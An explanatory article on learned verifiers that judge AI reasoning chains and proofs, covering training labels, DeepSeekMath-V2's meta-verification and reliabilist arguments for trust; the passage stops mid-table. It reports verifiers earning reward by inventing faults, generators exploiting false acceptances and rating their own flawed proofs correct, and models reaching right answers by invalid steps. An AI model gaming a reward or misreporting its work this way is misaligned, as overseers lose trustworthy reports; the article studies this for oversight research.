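# Trusting learned verifiers of reasoning chains without explicit rules

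## What it means to verify a reasoning chain

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually work through a hard problem step by step in writing before they answer. Verifying such a reasoning chain means judging whether its steps are sound. Mathematicians check one another's proofs, and computer programs check proofs written in a formal language. AI developers now also train models to check reasoning written in ordinary prose. These models are often right, but nobody can state the rule they follow. Researchers disagree about how much that matters for oversight, meaning a check on an AI system's reasoning that people can rely on.

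### A proof that 1 = 2

Let a and b be equal numbers, neither of them zero.

1. a = b
2. a² = ab (multiply both sides by a)
3. a² − b² = ab − b² (subtract b²)
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) (factor both sides)
5. a + b = b (divide both sides by a − b)
6. 2b = b (replace a with b)
7. 2 = 1 (divide both sides by b)

The error is in line 5. Since a equals b, a − b is zero, and division by zero has no meaning.

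One way to catch the error is to apply the rule that x = y can be inferred from xz = yz only if z is not zero. Anyone who applies it to line 5 has to show that a − b is not zero, and line 1 makes that impossible. Line 7 is also a division, but it satisfies the rule because the proof assumed at the start that b is not zero. Two people applying the rule independently would reach the same verdict on both lines, and a short program would too.

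Another way is to give the seven lines to a model that has learned from many examples of good and bad reasoning. *FAPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, includes a typical instruction. The model receives a problem, the correct answer and a solution cut into paragraphs numbered from 0. It must return the number of the earliest paragraph with an error, or −1 if it finds none. For the proof above, a good model will return the correct output, 4, and may add a sentence about dividing by zero. But it computes that output with billions of numerical weights, and nobody can identify which weights hold the rule about z. The model may have detected the zero divisor, or it may have matched a pattern because its training text contained this famous fallacy hundreds of times, and it would return 4 in both cases.

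A *reasoning chain* is a sequence of written steps leading from a problem to a conclusion, and the *generator* is the model that writes it. A *step* is one move in the chain, such as a line of algebra or a sentence that draws an inference. A *learned verifier* is a model trained on examples to judge whether a step, chain or proof is valid. An *explicit rule* is a stated criterion that anyone, or a simple program, can apply to a step and get the same verdict.

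A *formal proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The idea is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements in which each statement B either is an axiom or comes after two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Checking such a list only requires comparing symbols. Lean, the checker that appears most often in recent work on AI and mathematics, has a richer set of rules but works on the same principle.

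### Valid steps and true conclusions

*On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier, human or machine, as a function h that takes a problem x and the steps so far, s₁ to sₖ, and outputs YES if sₖ is a legitimate inference from x and the earlier steps, and NO otherwise. To check a whole chain, one runs h on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The verifier accepts the chain if every run outputs YES. Otherwise, the first NO marks the first faulty step. The definition does not restrict h's output after a fault, because a verdict on a step that relies on a faulty one is not useful.

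Whether a step is valid in this sense depends on the steps before it. Line 6 of the proof is false, since 2b does not equal b for any nonzero b, but it follows from lines 1 and 5. A verifier that accepted line 5 and rejected line 6 would detect that the proof contains an error but locate it at the wrong step.

A true conclusion can also come from an invalid step. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Language models often do this. For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators read solutions by a small model whose training had rewarded only correct final answers. The flaws behind correct answers fell into six classes, with 131 instances in all. The largest class, with 34 instances, was performing an operation without checking its precondition. In their example, a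 solution divides by x without ruling out x = 0. This is the same error as in line 5, but it does no harm here because x turns out to be 2.

Larger models had the same problem. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions for which all of the small model's correct answers had rested on bad reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 reached the right answer through flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 cases, and o4-mini did so in 12 of 25. The selection of questions inflates those rates, and both models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is today. They do show that checking the final answer can miss flawed reasoning in strong models too.

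A chain can also be valid throughout but useless. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) points out that its definition does not require a chain to make progress toward solving the problem, so a generator that wrote "a = b, therefore b = a" forty times would pass every check. The paper also lets steps be actions, such as booking a particular flight from Chicago to Sydney, where a verifier might check for safety or fit with the user's wishes. Nobody has axioms for those properties. Most of what AI systems write has no agreed formal language, which is much of the reason for wanting learned verifiers.

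### Two kinds of error

A verifier makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a flawed step or proof, and a *false rejection* when it fails a valid one. Logicians call these soundness errors and completeness errors. What counts as flawed depends on the verifier's purpose. Passing the 16/64 calculation is a false acceptance if the reasoning matters, as it does for oversight, but not if only the final answer matters.

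Balcan and colleagues argue that accepting a bad step usually does more harm than rejecting a good one. After a wrong rejection, the system can ask the generator to try again, but it builds on any bad step it accepts. Retries widen this gap because each flawed attempt is another chance for a false acceptance. If a verifier passes 5% of flawed chains and a generator that cannot solve the problem submits 20 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the errors are independent.

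False rejections also matter, since a verifier could avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything. They become more likely as chains get longer. A verifier that wrongly fails one valid step in a hundred, again independently, will pass a fully correct 50-step chain only about 60% of the time. That is tolerable if the generator can easily produce another correct chain. But if it finds a correct proof only once in a thousand attempts, replacing a rejected one will take about a thousand more.

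Real verifiers vary widely in how often they pass wrong answers and fail right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, a language model checking answers to MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and failed 16.2% of the right ones. In another, AceMath-7B-RM passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but failed 39.2% of right ones. The two models can't be ranked from these results because the test sets differed, but users need to know how often a verifier makes each kind of error, and a single accuracy figure would hide that.

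*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a more lopsided case, in which a model judged answers to olympiad-level problems. Nearly every answer the model rejected was wrong, but it rejected only 9–13% of the wrong answers, so its acceptance of an answer is almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

### A critique is not a criterion

Many learned verifiers output a written *critique*, a list of reported faults in a particular chain. A *criterion* is the standard the network actually applies to get from the text to the verdict. A verifier can produce many critiques while its verdicts remain unexplained, because no one, including its developers, knows its criterion.

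A verifier can give better reasons for its scores without scoring more accurately. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write an analysis of a proof and then score the proof 1, 0.5 or 0. The training reward depended on how close the score came to an expert's, so the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. To fix this, they added meta-verification, in which a second model checks that the reported faults exist and justify the score. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

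The system does have written guidelines. For instance, a score of 1 is for complete and rigorous proofs that justify every logical step. This guideline is not an explicit rule in the sense above, because two careful graders can apply it to the same proof and disagree about whether a step needed more justification.

Other studies find the same gap outside mathematics. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models' reasons for preferring one of two responses with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the better response about equally often, but o3-mini gave far fewer of the experts' reasons. In one example, the user wanted adverts of under 100 characters, and both models correctly chose response B. o3 correctly identified that response A broke the limit, while o3-mini chose B partly for its emoji and partly for a heading stating that the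 limit had been met. Even the best models matched only around 0.4 of the human reasons, though a model that misses an expert's reason may have a different good one.

A mismatch between a model's stated reasons and human reasons does not show what drove the model's verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) came closer to showing this. They had models judge pairs of summaries and changed only the labels, for example by swapping which summary was labeled as a language model's work. The models' explanations shifted substantially with the labels. The effect may be smaller for mathematical proofs, which leave less room for taste than summaries do.

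Critiques are still useful, because a reader can check the faults they report. Anyone who reads "line 5 divides by a − b, which is zero" can confirm it without trusting the model, and then has good reason to reject line 5. But this doesn't assure the reader that the model will judge the next proof correctly. A model's acceptance of a proof is harder to check, because a critique that reports no faults gives the reader nothing to confirm.

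A formal proof can be opaque too, even when the standard for accepting it is clear. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for humans to read, which the Lean community certified the day after its release. The checks did not explain the proof, but the rules by which Lean accepts each line are public, and anyone can run the checks again. With a learned verifier, nobody can read the standard of acceptance, even if the proof is a page of plain English.

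### What people do with a verdict

The least demanding use of a verifier is picking one of a generator's many attempts. An instruction in *V1* (2026) has the model rate a solution from 1 to 10 on its final answer alone, with no credit for method, which is sensible if only the answer matters. For proofs, Shao and colleagues started with 64 candidates per problem, ran 64 analyses on each, refined the best, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. When choosing among attempts, a verifier mostly has to rank good ones above bad ones, so it can still work if it is uniformly too harsh. But if no attempt is good, ranking selects the most convincing failure. Oversight therefore needs a verifier that can also reject the whole batch.

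Verdicts also serve as rewards in training. Shao and colleagues trained their proof generator to raise the score that the verifier gave its proofs. The verifier's mistakes then affect what the generator learns. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of mistake matters more than the rate, because random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a generator can learn to trigger may ruin it. For oversight, the verifier's errors must therefore be ones that the generator cannot find and exploit, which is a much stronger requirement than a low error rate on a fixed test.

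Verification can also mean auditing, in which a person receives the verdict. A prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tells the model to flag flawed reasoning even when the answer is right, and to identify the first bad step. Mathematicians already use AI this way. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), published by Proofs and Prompts, Tim Gehrunger writes that many colleagues told him they run drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real.

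That is an impressive record for the flags, but we don't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers it passed, since finding out would have meant reading all of them closely. An auditor can check a flag in an afternoon but has to trust the verifier when it flags nothing. Oversight depends mainly on whether that trust is justified, because people will mostly act on the reasoning that a verifier passes.

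### Three positions

Disputes about learned verifiers concern steps for which nobody has written down a rule, or for which applying one would take more work than anyone can do. Line 5 is undisputed because its rule is easy to state and a learned verifier's verdict agrees with it.

Some hold that a verifier that has been right often enough on cases people could check deserves trust on similar cases, even if no one can state its criterion. Opponents hold that a verdict counts as oversight only when it rests on explicit rules that someone else can apply to the same step with the same result. A middle position is to trust a learned verdict only within a larger procedure that uses human spot checks, meta-verification or formal proof to catch the verifier's mistakes.

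## How verifiers are trained to judge steps and proofs

Developers train a learned verifier on labeled examples instead of giving it a rule for valid inference. They collect reasoning chains, label each chain or step, and adjust the network's weights until its outputs come close to the labels. What the verifier learns to detect therefore depends heavily on where the labels came from. The first labels came from checking final answers, and later ones came from human readers and then from a model's attempts to finish each partial solution. Since 2025, verifiers have supplied some of the labels for training their successors. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general trend as a move from human judgments of single cases to evaluators that developers can reuse on new ones.

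### Labels from final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for training verifiers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They assembled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. For each training problem, a generator wrote 100 solutions, and a program labeled each solution 1 if its final number was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training on such labels is called *outcome supervision*.

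Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was a language model with a small extra output, a score r for the probability that the solution is correct. Training minimized the squared error (r − y)², where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. Most later verifiers of this type minimize the cross-entropy, −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], which penalizes confident mistakes more. Cobbe and colleagues tried both losses and saw almost no difference.

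At test time, the generator produced 100 solutions to each new problem, and the verifier selected the one it scored highest. With this setup, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier.

The labels contain no information about individual steps, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning is labeled correct. A verifier that fitted the labels perfectly would accept every such solution. Real verifiers fit them imperfectly, which sometimes helps. In one of the hand-picked examples from Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with a right answer and a faulty explanation. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found the same tendency across GSM8K, where their outcome-trained verifiers agreed more closely with human judgments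 of the steps than with the answer labels they had trained on. Presumably, checking the arithmetic is one of the easier ways to predict whether a grade-school answer is right. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier still worked well on the solutions of a much larger generator, and they suspected that it often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking thoroughly. Answer labels are compatible with both heuristics and thorough checking, so developers can't tell from the labels which one the network has learned.

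### Labels from human readers

*Process supervision* labels each step of a solution. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. The researchers labeled every step before the first major mistake "correct" and the rest "incorrect". They dropped about a fifth of the data, mostly from annotators who disagreed too often with others, which left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

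When a verifier chose the answer, outcome supervision and process supervision led to similar rates of wrong final answers, 16.6% and 14.8%. They differed more in the reasoning behind right answers. Among systems trained by reinforcement learning with a final-answer check as the reward, the best made a reasoning error in 12.4% of its right-answer solutions, compared with 3.8% for the best system trained on step labels. Using an outcome-trained verifier's score as the reward instead reduced the 12.4% rate to 5.5%.

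These percentages depend on who rates the solutions. The 3.8% is an average over two raters per solution. It falls to 0.5% if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and rises to 7.1% if one rater is enough. Raters who read the same definition of a major mistake disagreed about which steps in grade-school arithmetic solutions contained one, so the definition was not an explicit rule.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, with only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress toward the solution. Every other step was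 negative. "Reasonable" leaves room for judgment, and labelers qualified if they matched the researchers' labels on at least 75% of the screening questions.

The researchers mostly sent labelers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier, because each of these had to contain an error that the verifier had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. Labelers stopped at the first step they rated negative.

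A verifier trained on step labels is a *process reward model*. It outputs a probability for each possible label at the end of each step, and training minimizes the cross-entropy summed over the steps. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, and lowering one of them to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.17.

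Lightman and colleagues compared the two forms of supervision using 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, all written by one generator. They measured how often the solution a verifier scored highest among N had the right answer (*best-of-N*). The process-supervised verifier's choice was right on 78.2% of the problems. The outcome-supervised verifier did only slightly better than a majority vote among the answers, and the gap between the verifiers grew with N. On recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, which the models could not have seen in training, the process-supervised verifier chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised verifier.

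The two verifiers had trained on different solutions, so the difference in their performance could not be attributed to the labels alone. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using their best process-supervised verifier in place of human labelers. They trained small verifiers on identical solutions and varied only the labels. The verifiers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to step labels showing where a failed solution went wrong, whereas an answer label shows only that it did.

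But best-of-N scores depend only on final answers. These results show that step labels make a verifier better at finding solutions with right answers, but they don't show how well it recognizes an invalid step.

### Labels from rollouts

Paying people to read 75,000 solutions is expensive, and harder problems need more expert readers. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the readers with a model. Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same method in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*. To label a step, a model called the completer writes N continuations from that step, or *rollouts*, each ending in an answer. A program compares these answers with the known correct answer. The step's *soft label* is the share of rollouts that end in the correct answer. Its *hard label* is 1 if at least one rollout does, and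 0 otherwise.

Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and the correct answer is 210. A solution begins by pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, and concludes that the 10 pairs each add up to 20. This step is wrong because 1 + 20 is 21. The completer then writes eight rollouts from this step. Five multiply 10 by 20 and answer 200. The other three add up a pair again, get 21, and answer 210. The soft label is therefore 3/8. The hard label is 1, which marks the wrong step as correct in the training data.

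Another solution begins with the observation that the sum equals the coefficient of x in the product (1 + x)(1 + 2x)(1 + 3x)…(1 + 20x). This is true because the x terms in the expansion are x, 2x, 3x and so on up to 20x, but it is a very inefficient way to add twenty numbers. If all eight rollouts try the expansion and fail to reach the correct answer, both labels are 0, and the training data marks a valid step as wrong.

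A rollout label measures a step's *promise*, the chance that the completer (the model that continues the solution) will reach the right answer from that step. A stronger completer recovers from more wrong steps and succeeds more often from correct but awkward ones. The same line of algebra can therefore get a different label when developers switch completers, even though switching doesn't affect whether the line follows from the earlier ones.

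More rollouts make this error more likely. If each rollout from a wrong step reaches the right answer with probability p, the hard label marks that step correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ after N rollouts. For p = 0.1, that is 34% with 4 rollouts, 57% with 8 and more than 99% with 64. *Math-Shepherd* reports this effect in a comparison of hard labels with manual labels for 160 steps of GSM8K solutions. The two agreed 86% of the time at N = 4, but less often as N grew further. Zihan Wang and colleagues stress the opposite error, in which an imperfect completer fails to reach the right answer from good steps, so the labels underrate them.

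How step scores should be combined also depends on whether they measure validity or promise. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the ones before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If each score estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, multiplying the scores counts the same risk repeatedly. A solution whose promise rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98 gets a product of 0.13, although it is nearly certain to be right. Zihan Wang and colleagues got better results from the highest step score than from the product or the lowest score.

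In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested how much the difference hurts a verifier's performance. They had first trained a process reward model on rollout labels, the usual method, with disappointing results, so they trained otherwise similar verifiers on labels from three sources. The first measure in the table comes from ProcessBench, a test in which a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first error and the share of correct solutions that it accepts.

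| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model asked to judge each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human readers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The verifier trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. On the hardest problems in the test, it found the first error in 29.8% of flawed solutions and passed 86.3% of correct ones, although its labels covered only the easier MATH problems. The verifier trained on rollouts found the first error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and passed 54.4% of correct ones.

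Best-of-8 accuracy ranked the three verifiers in reverse order, but the differences are about a point and a simple majority vote beat all three with 66.2%, so the reversal may be noise. Still, the 16-point difference in finding errors did not show up in best-of-8 accuracy. The same caution applies to the earlier claim in *Math-Shepherd* that its rollout labels outperformed PRM800K on MATH problems, because that test also measured which verifier picked more right answers. The solutions in PRM800K also came from GPT-4, whose mistakes may have differed from those of the models in that test.

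Zhang and colleagues looked separately at solutions with right answers but wrong steps, which matter most for oversight because checking the answer can't catch them. A verifier they trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located the error in 3.8% of these solutions on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on PRM800K. They also found that four published process reward models gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. These models were in effect checking answers.

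Their remedy was to keep a solution for training only if the rollouts and a judging model agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the data survived this filter, and a verifier trained on that portion found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Keeping the lenient hard label, which counts a step as correct if at least one rollout from it succeeds, also helped. Every stricter threshold gave worse results, presumably because it mislabeled more of the difficult but valid steps as errors.

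### Verifiers that write critiques

The best process reward model that Zhang and colleagues built scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to act as a critic, scored 87.9. A process reward model has to score the text in a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning before it decides can redo a calculation or try a special case. It can also judge a proof, which often has no final answer for a program to check.

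DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, is the most fully documented attempt to train a learned verifier for proofs. Shao and colleagues gathered 17,503 contest problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, favoring olympiads and problems that ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them and repeatedly revised them. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of these 0, 0.5 or 1.

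The verifier writes an analysis that ends in a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|. For a proof that the expert scored 0, a verifier score of 1 gets a reward of 0, a score of 0.5 gets 0.5, and a score of 0 gets 1. This reward is multiplied by a format factor, which is 1 if the response contains a prescribed phrase and a boxed score, and 0 otherwise.

The verifier is then trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several analyses of the same proof, and an update to its weights makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the expert scored a proof 0 and four analyses score it 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.625, so the update favors the first two. One of these may have found the fatal error while the other made up a different one, but both get the same reward, a problem that meta-verification was meant to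 fix.

To train the meta-verifier, experts scored the verifier's analyses on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. A second model learned to reproduce these scores, and its score became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's score

An analysis that gives the right score but cites only invented faults should now earn 0 instead of 1. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, which suggests that the change worked, but the meta-verifier measured this rise after its own ratings had become part of the training target. Shao and colleagues do not report expert ratings of the analyses from before and after the change.

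Meta-verification also checks only the faults a verifier reports, not the ones it misses. The meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that finds no faults as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score factor penalizes a missed fault, and because the factors are multiplied, a verifier can earn more by reporting no faults than by reporting a wrong one. Consider a proof that the expert scored 0.5, and a verifier that gives signs of detecting a problem but cannot locate it. If it scores the proof 0.5 and names a fault that does not exist, it earns 1 × 0 = 0. If it reports no faults and scores the proof 1, it earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Under the original reward, the same two responses would have earned 1 and 0.5. So the new reward discourages false reports of faults partly at the risk of more false acceptances. Overall score accuracy did not change, but that figure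 could hide a shift from one kind of error to the other.

### How far the rubric is a rule

The verifier receives a written rubric with each proof, but the rubric is mostly not an explicit rule, since careful graders can disagree about whether a proof deserves a 1. They can disagree just as much about the lower scores, because one grader may see an omitted detail (0.5) where another sees a severe omission (0).

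One clause, which is closer to an explicit rule, prevents a proof that cites a result from a paper from scoring 1 unless it also proves that result. Two readers will usually agree on whether a proof cites something without proving it, but someone must still decide whether the accompanying proof is correct. The format check is the only criterion in the reward that a simple program applies, and it has nothing to do with mathematics.

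The rubric doesn't determine what the verifier learns, because the training reward compares the verifier's scores with the experts' scores, not with the rubric itself. If the experts were lenient about missing details in geometry and strict about them in number theory, the verifier would get a higher reward by copying that habit than by applying the rubric evenly. The rubric describes roughly what the scores mean, which helps anyone who wants to dispute one, but people can't derive the score from it.

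### Training the generator, and labeling without people

Shao and colleagues used the verifier's score to train a proof generator. They found that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in the same response tended to rate the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws, so they rewarded the assessment too. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the reward, and the remaining 0.24 depends on whether the generator's assessment matches the verifier's score and passes meta-verification. A correct proof with a correct assessment receives the full reward of 1, while a worthless proof receives 0.24 if the generator correctly reports its faults and nothing if it rates the proof perfect.

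As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. The team first had the verifier write several analyses of each proof to help the experts, and then automated the procedure:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports faults, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
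3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis found a fault that survived the assessments, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but give no figures.

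The procedure assumes that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it, and that the verifier will eventually find a flaw in any flawed proof if it looks often enough. The first assumption is plausible, since a reader can easily confirm the division by zero in the proof that 1 = 2 once it is pointed out. The second is harder to guarantee. If each analysis has a 5% chance of catching a flaw, and the chances are independent, then 64 analyses all miss it only 3.8% of the time. But the analyses come from one network, and if it never detects a certain type of flaw, more analyses will not help. A proof with only that type of flaw gets the label 1, and the next verifier trains on it as an example of a correct proof. Expert labels can also be wrong, but their errors do not come from the verifier under training.

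### Who graded the results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with the pool described in the introduction, 64 proofs with 64 analyses of each. In each round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. The search ran for at most 16 rounds. A single model, the final generator, both wrote and checked the proofs.

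Experts graded the proofs this process produced for three contests. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 of 120 points, while the best human score was 90. Experts working with DeepSeek also used the grading guidelines of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, to grade the system's proofs for that benchmark.

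The verifier itself graded two other sets of results. In the first, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league. Each proof's score was the majority verdict of eight analyses by the final verifier. DeepSeek had trained its generator to score well with successive versions of that verifier, and the other two models had no such training, so the comparison favors DeepSeek's model by an unknown amount. In the second, the verifier's scores for proofs of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist rose over successive revisions, but this is not independent evidence that the proofs became more correct.

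Therefore, only the expert-graded results bear on whether the verifier can be trusted. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses, and that where the system failed, it typically identified real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the verdicts were informative about hard proofs with no answer to check. But it comes from 24 contest problems, and "typically" allows for exceptions, which they don't count.

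### Tools, repeated checks and formal labels in 2026

Newer verifiers often work in several turns and use tools. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check a solution in two directions. Working forward, it splits the solution into small steps and checks whether each is enough to justify the next. Working backward, it starts from the answer and checks whether the solution meets every condition in the problem. In both directions, it writes a plan, follows it, running Python code where a calculation needs checking, and then outputs "true" or "false".

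The team trained the verifier in two stages. First, a language model wrote example checks, the team kept only those with the right verdict, and the verifier learned to imitate about 15,000 of them. Reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples then gave the verifier +1 when its verdict matched the solution's true label and −1 when it did not. The reward depends only on the verdict, so in principle a check that reaches the right verdict through mistaken reasoning still earns +1, which is the same loophole that DeepSeek had to close.

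The Python calls make the verdict easier to audit. If the verifier runs code to confirm that 10 × 21 is 210, anyone can rerun it and get the same result. But the verifier still relies on learned judgment to decide which claims to test, how to turn a sentence into code and what the output implies for the solution. In best-of-128 selection on MATH-500, it chose a correct answer 79.0% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the smaller of the Qwen team's process reward models. On the easier GSM8K it did slightly worse, at 93.3% against 95.4%. These figures again count right answers rather than valid steps.

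*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies meta-verification to advanced proofs. Its meta-verifier rewards an analysis according to how well it agrees with experts' findings about the proof. This could close the gap in DeepSeek's version, where an analysis that missed every fault could still get full marks. The resulting system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. If a flawed proof passes one check half the time, it passes eight independent checks 0.4% of the time. Requiring all eight also causes more false rejections, since a valid proof that passes each check 98% of the time passes all eight only 85% of the time.

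*LeanPRM* (2026) changes the source of the labels instead. It trains a verifier for prose proofs on step labels grounded in the formal checker Lean, which brings explicit rules into the training data for the first time among the kinds of label described here. Lean checks only the formal counterpart of a prose step, so a label can be no more reliable than the match between the two. The trained verifier is still a network that judges the prose by a criterion nobody has written down.

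## The case for trusting a verifier by its track record

If experts have confirmed nearly all of a verifier's verdicts on thousands of proofs, it seems reasonable to trust its verdict on the next one without knowing how it works. People already trust thermometers and experienced colleagues on this basis. The philosophical theory behind this is *reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs.

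### Goldman's argument

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman notes that we ordinarily consider beliefs unjustified if they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalization, and usually consider them justified if they come from perception, memory or good reasoning. He argues that this is because wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to error, while perception and memory mostly lead to truth. This also explains why justification comes in degrees. Someone who thinks they saw a mountain goat has a better-justified belief after a good look from 30 yards than after a glimpse from far away, because good looks are right more often.

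A person can be justified in a belief without being able to say what justifies it. Someone can learn a fact from excellent evidence, forget the evidence, and still be justified in believing it. Goldman makes a similar point about logic. People very quickly see that a simple logical truth holds, but they can't break this act into parts by introspection, and some savants can't report how they compute their answers.

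Applied to a learned verifier, the argument runs as follows:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs.
2. This holds even if the believer can't explain how the process works.
3. A certain verifier is right about nearly all proofs of a certain kind.
4. Someone who accepts its verdict on a new proof of that kind therefore forms a belief by a reliable process.
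5. So that person is justified in believing the verdict, even though nobody can state the verifier's criterion.

Goldman's theory doesn't quite extend to line 4, because he decided, with some hesitation, to count only processes inside the believer's nervous system. He also declined to say how reliable a process must be, because the everyday notion of justification is vague about this, but anyone who uses a verifier for oversight has to choose a threshold.

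Long reasoning chains pose a further difficulty. Goldman calls a reasoning process *conditionally reliable* if its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are true, which resembles judging a step on the assumption that the earlier steps are sound. He concedes in a note that a long series of fairly reliable processes can be extremely unreliable. If each step that a verifier accepts has a 98% chance of being valid, given that the earlier steps are, a chain of 50 accepted steps has only a 36% chance of being valid throughout. The relevant track record is therefore the one on whole chains of similar length.

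### Reliable programs

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, extended reliabilism to computer simulations. A simulation runs through far more steps than a person could check, so if justification required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe the result. Their *computational reliabilism* holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Unlike Goldman, they also expect a researcher who calls a method reliable to give reasons for thinking so. They list four sources of such reasons, which have rough counterparts for learned verifiers:

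| Source of reliability | For a simulation | For a learned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the code solves the intended equations and that the results match measurements | Compare verdicts with those of experts on proofs outside the training data |
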